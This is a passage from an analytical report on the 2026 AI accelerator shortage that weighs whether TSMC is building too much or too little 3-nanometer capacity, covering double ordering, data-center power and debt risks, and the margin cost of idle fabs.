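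The evidence supports moderate confidence that packaging was the immediate limit on accelerator supply in mid-2026. Wafer shortages are likely to last longer, because customers can send some packaging work to other companies but must redesign a chip to move it to another foundry. TSMC's new 3-nanometer fabs will also add very little capacity before 2028. The August ramp's benefit to AI companies will depend on how much packaging and memory are available in early 2027, when the first of the extra wafers leave the fab.

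## Is TSMC building too much, or too little?

TSMC built too little for 2026, and it has told investors on every earnings call since April that it can't meet demand. Whether it is now building too much for 2028 is harder to judge. Customers may be ordering more than they need, some data centers are late, and debt is funding part of the AI build-out. But an extra 3-nanometer fab is a fairly safe investment because, by a rough calculation, it would cover its costs with less than a third of its capacity in use.

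### A late start

Chiam and colleagues argue that AI demand caught TSMC "flat-footed". They date the start of the AI build-out to late 2022 and point out that TSMC's yearly spending didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025. The record supports them, since spending fell from $36.3 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years.

If TSMC had kept spending at the 2022 rate, it would have spent $12.4 billion more over 2023 and 2024 than it did. Morgan Stanley estimates that every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity costs $300 million, so the extra money would have bought tools for about 41,000 more 3-nanometer wafers a month. If demand in mid-2026 was 30% to 50% above supply, as analysts assumed, the shortage was perhaps 45,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. The extra spending could therefore have closed much of the gap, though some of it would have gone to buildings and other nodes.

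In 2023 TSMC had good reasons to hold back on expanding 3-nanometer capacity. Its sales were falling, and the press reported that Apple had cut its 3-nanometer orders. In July TSMC told investors that AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and that it expected their share to reach the low teens within five years. Most AI chips then used 5-nanometer wafers, and the main shortage was in packaging. Extra 3-nanometer tools would probably have stood idle until 2025.

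TSMC's spending in 2024 is harder to defend. TSMC says its revenue from AI accelerators more than tripled that year, while its capital spending fell slightly. A fab approved early that year could have opened in 2026 or early 2027.

TSMC has kept raising its forecasts since then. In January 2026 it expected AI revenue to grow by a mid- to high-50s percentage a year over five years. When an analyst asked for an update in July, Wei gave no number and said only that growth was "stronger and stronger and stronger", according to LSEG's transcript. He told another analyst that capacity growth "now is bigger" than the rates TSMC had shown at its spring symposium.

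Some analysts doubt that even the larger plans are enough. In October Lu Hsing-chih, a veteran chip analyst, questioned whether spending nearly $100 billion a year would let TSMC keep up with its customers, Newtalk reported. He is probably right about 2027, because TSMC can't finish a fab it hasn't started by then, however much it spends. Chiam and colleagues expected a shortage of clean-room space to keep supply below demand for two years from March 2026. They also expected 3-nanometer lines to run at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, which would leave little room to raise output at the existing fabs.

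### Customers looking elsewhere

A long shortage gives customers a reason to try other manufacturers, and several have. Most of the examples below come from Chiam and colleagues.

| Customer | Alternative | What has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Samsung | AI5 and AI6 chips, with TSMC as a second manufacturer |
| Nvidia | Samsung | Some data center work |
| Amazon and Google | Intel | Some packaging for Trainium and TPU chips |
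| Elon Musk's companies | Terafab | A planned fab of their own |

None of these customers has left TSMC, and Wei welcomed Intel's packaging as a way to sell more wafers. But Intel has the support of the US government, and Wei called it a "formidable" competitor in April. On the same call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that customers had gone elsewhere mainly because TSMC's capacity was tight. Wei didn't dispute this and replied that TSMC was building a new fab to meet demand, according to TSMC's transcript.

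In June, Wei dismissed concerns that South Korea would overtake Taiwan's AI supply chain, Wang reported. A month later, he told analysts that a customer needs about five years to learn a chipmaker's technology, make test chips and wait for capacity.

Customers are slow to switch chipmakers, which protects TSMC for now but also hides the damage from the shortage. A customer that starts working with Samsung in 2026 might not move large orders until around 2031. Losing an order during a shortage also doesn't reduce TSMC's revenue, because another customer takes the wafers. Revenue growth of 44% in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the shortage has done no harm.

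TSMC seems to be taking its rivals more seriously. In April Wei said the company planned capacity around customers' demand, not in response to competitors. In July he said it considered the competition whenever it thought about business. By October he was telling investors that TSMC didn't intend to leave any business for others, according to 张.

Wei's position on Terafab also changed. When an analyst asked about it in April, he said there were no shortcuts in the foundry business. In October he said TSMC was considering working with the project, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports. If TSMC runs the fabs there, as Wei insists it must, Terafab would become a source of capacity instead of a possible rival.

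### Forecasts that can't all be true

Wei doesn't take his customers' forecasts at face value. In July he said he believed each of them was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". He attributed this to ambition, since a chief executive's job is to be aggressive. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, which he admitted might be wrong.

Chip designers' forecasts can add up to more than customers will buy, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose cloud companies will buy 100 units of computing next year from three chip designers. The first designer expects to win half of the market, the second 40% and the third 30%. Each plan is reasonable, but together the designers ask TSMC for enough wafers to make 120 units. If TSMC builds enough capacity for all of them, a sixth of it will sit idle.

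Double ordering makes this worse. Customers who padded their orders to get around rationing, or placed the same order with two suppliers, may cancel the excess once supply improves, just as new fabs open.

Double counting probably doesn't explain all of TSMC's capacity shortage. If orders are 30% to 50% above supply and real demand is a sixth lower than orders, demand would still exceed supply by about 8% to 25%.

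To make its own estimate of demand, TSMC also studies the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips. This catches some double counting, because a cloud company knows its total budget even if each of its chip suppliers hopes for a larger share. In October, according to iNews24, TSMC said it had weighed those companies' spending plans, finances, construction and power supply, and still found that demand exceeded supply.

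### Power and debt

Chips that arrive before a data center has electricity go into storage, and their buyer may then order fewer. In January, TSMC said the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck, according to StatementDog's summary of the call. By October, TSMC had sent teams to check construction and power at US data centers. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

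There was reason to check, because a June report found that construction had begun on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian site relaying The Register. TSMC's customers may have chosen better sites than the average developer, which would explain the better feedback, but TSMC hasn't published its findings.

Data center delays wouldn't necessarily leave TSMC's fabs idle. Even after the increase to 180,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, TSMC would be 15,000 to 45,000 short of demand. AI chips used roughly 95,000 a month in 2026, so if delays cut that by a quarter, AI companies would need about 24,000 fewer. Other customers could probably take most of those wafers.

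Financing is a more serious risk because trouble there could reduce many customers' orders at once. In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble in one place more likely to spread.

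Financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips. Wei said in July that TSMC had no such arrangements, after Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research noted that some of its direct customers did. TSMC therefore has no loans to AI companies that could go bad, but it may be building fabs for orders that depend on such financing.

Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of TSMC's October results, amid calls to slow AI development and doubts about whether AI companies could fund their plans as interest rates rose. TSMC responded that it saw no sign of slowing demand, but it would probably be among the last to see one because customers reserve wafers long in advance. Its site visits can show that a data center will open on time, but not whether it will earn enough to repay its debts.

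Other suppliers share the worry. Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, said in September that companies throughout the supply chain were under great pressure to expand and couldn't help wondering whether the investment would pay off, Cailianshe reported.

Wei expects demand to stay very strong until "probably 2029, 2030", but he told analysts in July that he wasn't sure whether it would dip along the way. The new 3-nanometer fabs open between 2027 and the end of 2028, and a slump in those years would come when their equipment is newest and most expensive to leave idle.

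### What a wrong guess costs

A fab costs almost as much to own when it is idle as when it is full. TSMC depreciates its tools over about five years, and that charge stays the same when orders fall. The table shows the effect for a fab that can make 25,000 wafers a month. The assumptions are $7.5 billion of tools, a price of $20,000 per wafer, and $3,000 of other costs for each wafer made.

| Capacity in use | Depreciation per wafer | Gross margin |
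|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5,000 | 60% |
| 75% | $6,700 | 52% |
| 50% | $10,000 | 35% |
| 29% | $17,000 | 0% |
| Any level, once the tools are paid off | None | 85% |

A real fab's margin would fall faster, because it also has to pay for the building and for staff it can't send home.

TSMC's last downturn shows the same effect across the whole company. Demand for phones and PCs fell after the pandemic, and customers used up the chips they had stockpiled. TSMC's annual reports show that shipments dropped from the equivalent of 15.3 million 12-inch wafers in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023. The company had capacity for about 16 million that year, so roughly a quarter went unused. Gross margin fell from 59.6% to 54.4%.

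Revenue fell by $6.6 billion and gross profit by about $7.5 billion. TSMC made 22% fewer wafers, but its production costs rose slightly. Idle tools were one cause, and another was that 3-nanometer production was in its expensive first year.

The downturn also followed a shortage in which TSMC spent a record share of its revenue on new capacity, which may be why it was slow to expand again. Yet the advanced fabs from the earlier expansion were full again within about two years. In a growing market, a fab that opens too early can still pay for itself, but its owner has to carry the cost until demand catches up.

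TSMC can afford another mistake of that size. If its gross margin fell by 5.2 points, that would cost it about $9 billion on 2026 revenue, not counting lost sales. It had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, twice its 2026 spending budget. In the third quarter, its operations brought in more than double what it spent on fabs. Its long-term target is a gross margin of at least 56% over the whole business cycle, 10 points below the third-quarter figure, so it has room for some bad years.

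Building too little can cost TSMC more than building too much. If the fab in the table stands empty for a year, TSMC loses $1.5 billion in depreciation. If TSMC doesn't build it and could have sold every wafer, it gives up $3.6 billion of gross profit. On those figures, building makes sense even if the chance of filling the fab is only about 30%.

That calculation overstates the case for building, because customers who can't get wafers may wait instead of leaving. If they wait, TSMC makes the sale later and keeps its fabs full in the meantime. Higher utilization helped raise its gross margin from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. TSMC can comfortably live with a moderate shortage as long as its rivals can't take advantage of it.

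When TSMC builds too little, its customers lose much more than it does. A $20,000 wafer yields between 6 and 23 Rubin GPUs, which at an assumed $30,000 each would sell for about $190,000 to $680,000. AI companies lose sales too. Chiam and colleagues write that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. TSMC bears almost all the cost of an idle fab, while other companies bear most of the cost of a fab it didn't build. Its caution in 2024 could therefore have been reasonable for TSMC but a costly mistake for the AI industry.

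Larger advance payments would move some of the risk to the customers who want the capacity. In June, TSMC held NT$234 billion (about $7.4 billion) in advance payments, only about 12% of its 2026 spending budget.

*TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that investors worried in July that overseas fabs would reduce TSMC's profits. Those fabs can also absorb less of a drop in orders because they start with a lower margin.

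### Why 3-nanometer is a safer bet

A new node usually lowers TSMC's profits at first, since its tools are new and its yields are still improving. In July chief financial officer Wendell Huang expected the 2-nanometer ramp to take 3 to 4 percentage points off the company's gross margin in the second half of 2026. He had said in April that the gross margin on 3-nanometer would pass the company average in the same period. TSMC already knows how to make 3-nanometer wafers and has customers for them in phones, cars and memory as well as AI.

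TSMC's oldest 3-nanometer tools will also start to become fully depreciated in 2027. The press estimated output at about 65,000 wafers a month in September 2023 and reported 180,000 for late 2026. By the end of 2028, roughly a third of those 180,000 wafers could come from fully depreciated tools. In the example above, full depreciation raises the margin from 60% to 85%, so in a slump TSMC could cut prices on those wafers and still make money.

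The new fabs won't have that protection. Tools that enter service in Tainan in 2028 will depreciate until about 2033, several years past the end of Wei's forecast. By then the largest AI customers will probably have moved to newer nodes, as AMD has already begun to do.

At full output, the four new fabs would bring TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity to about 266,000 wafers a month. That is 18% to 36% more than customers wanted in mid-2026, if analysts were right about the shortage. If a sixth of that demand was double counting, real demand would have to grow by 42% to 64% to fill that capacity. Growth on that scale is possible, since TSMC's 3-nanometer revenue grew by 71% in the year to the second quarter, but phone companies will be moving to 2-nanometer chips at the same time.

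If demand falls short, TSMC could refit a half-empty 3-nanometer line for 2-nanometer production, much as it is now converting 5-nanometer tools. This would help if customers had moved to 2-nanometer chips, but not if they had stopped buying AI chips.
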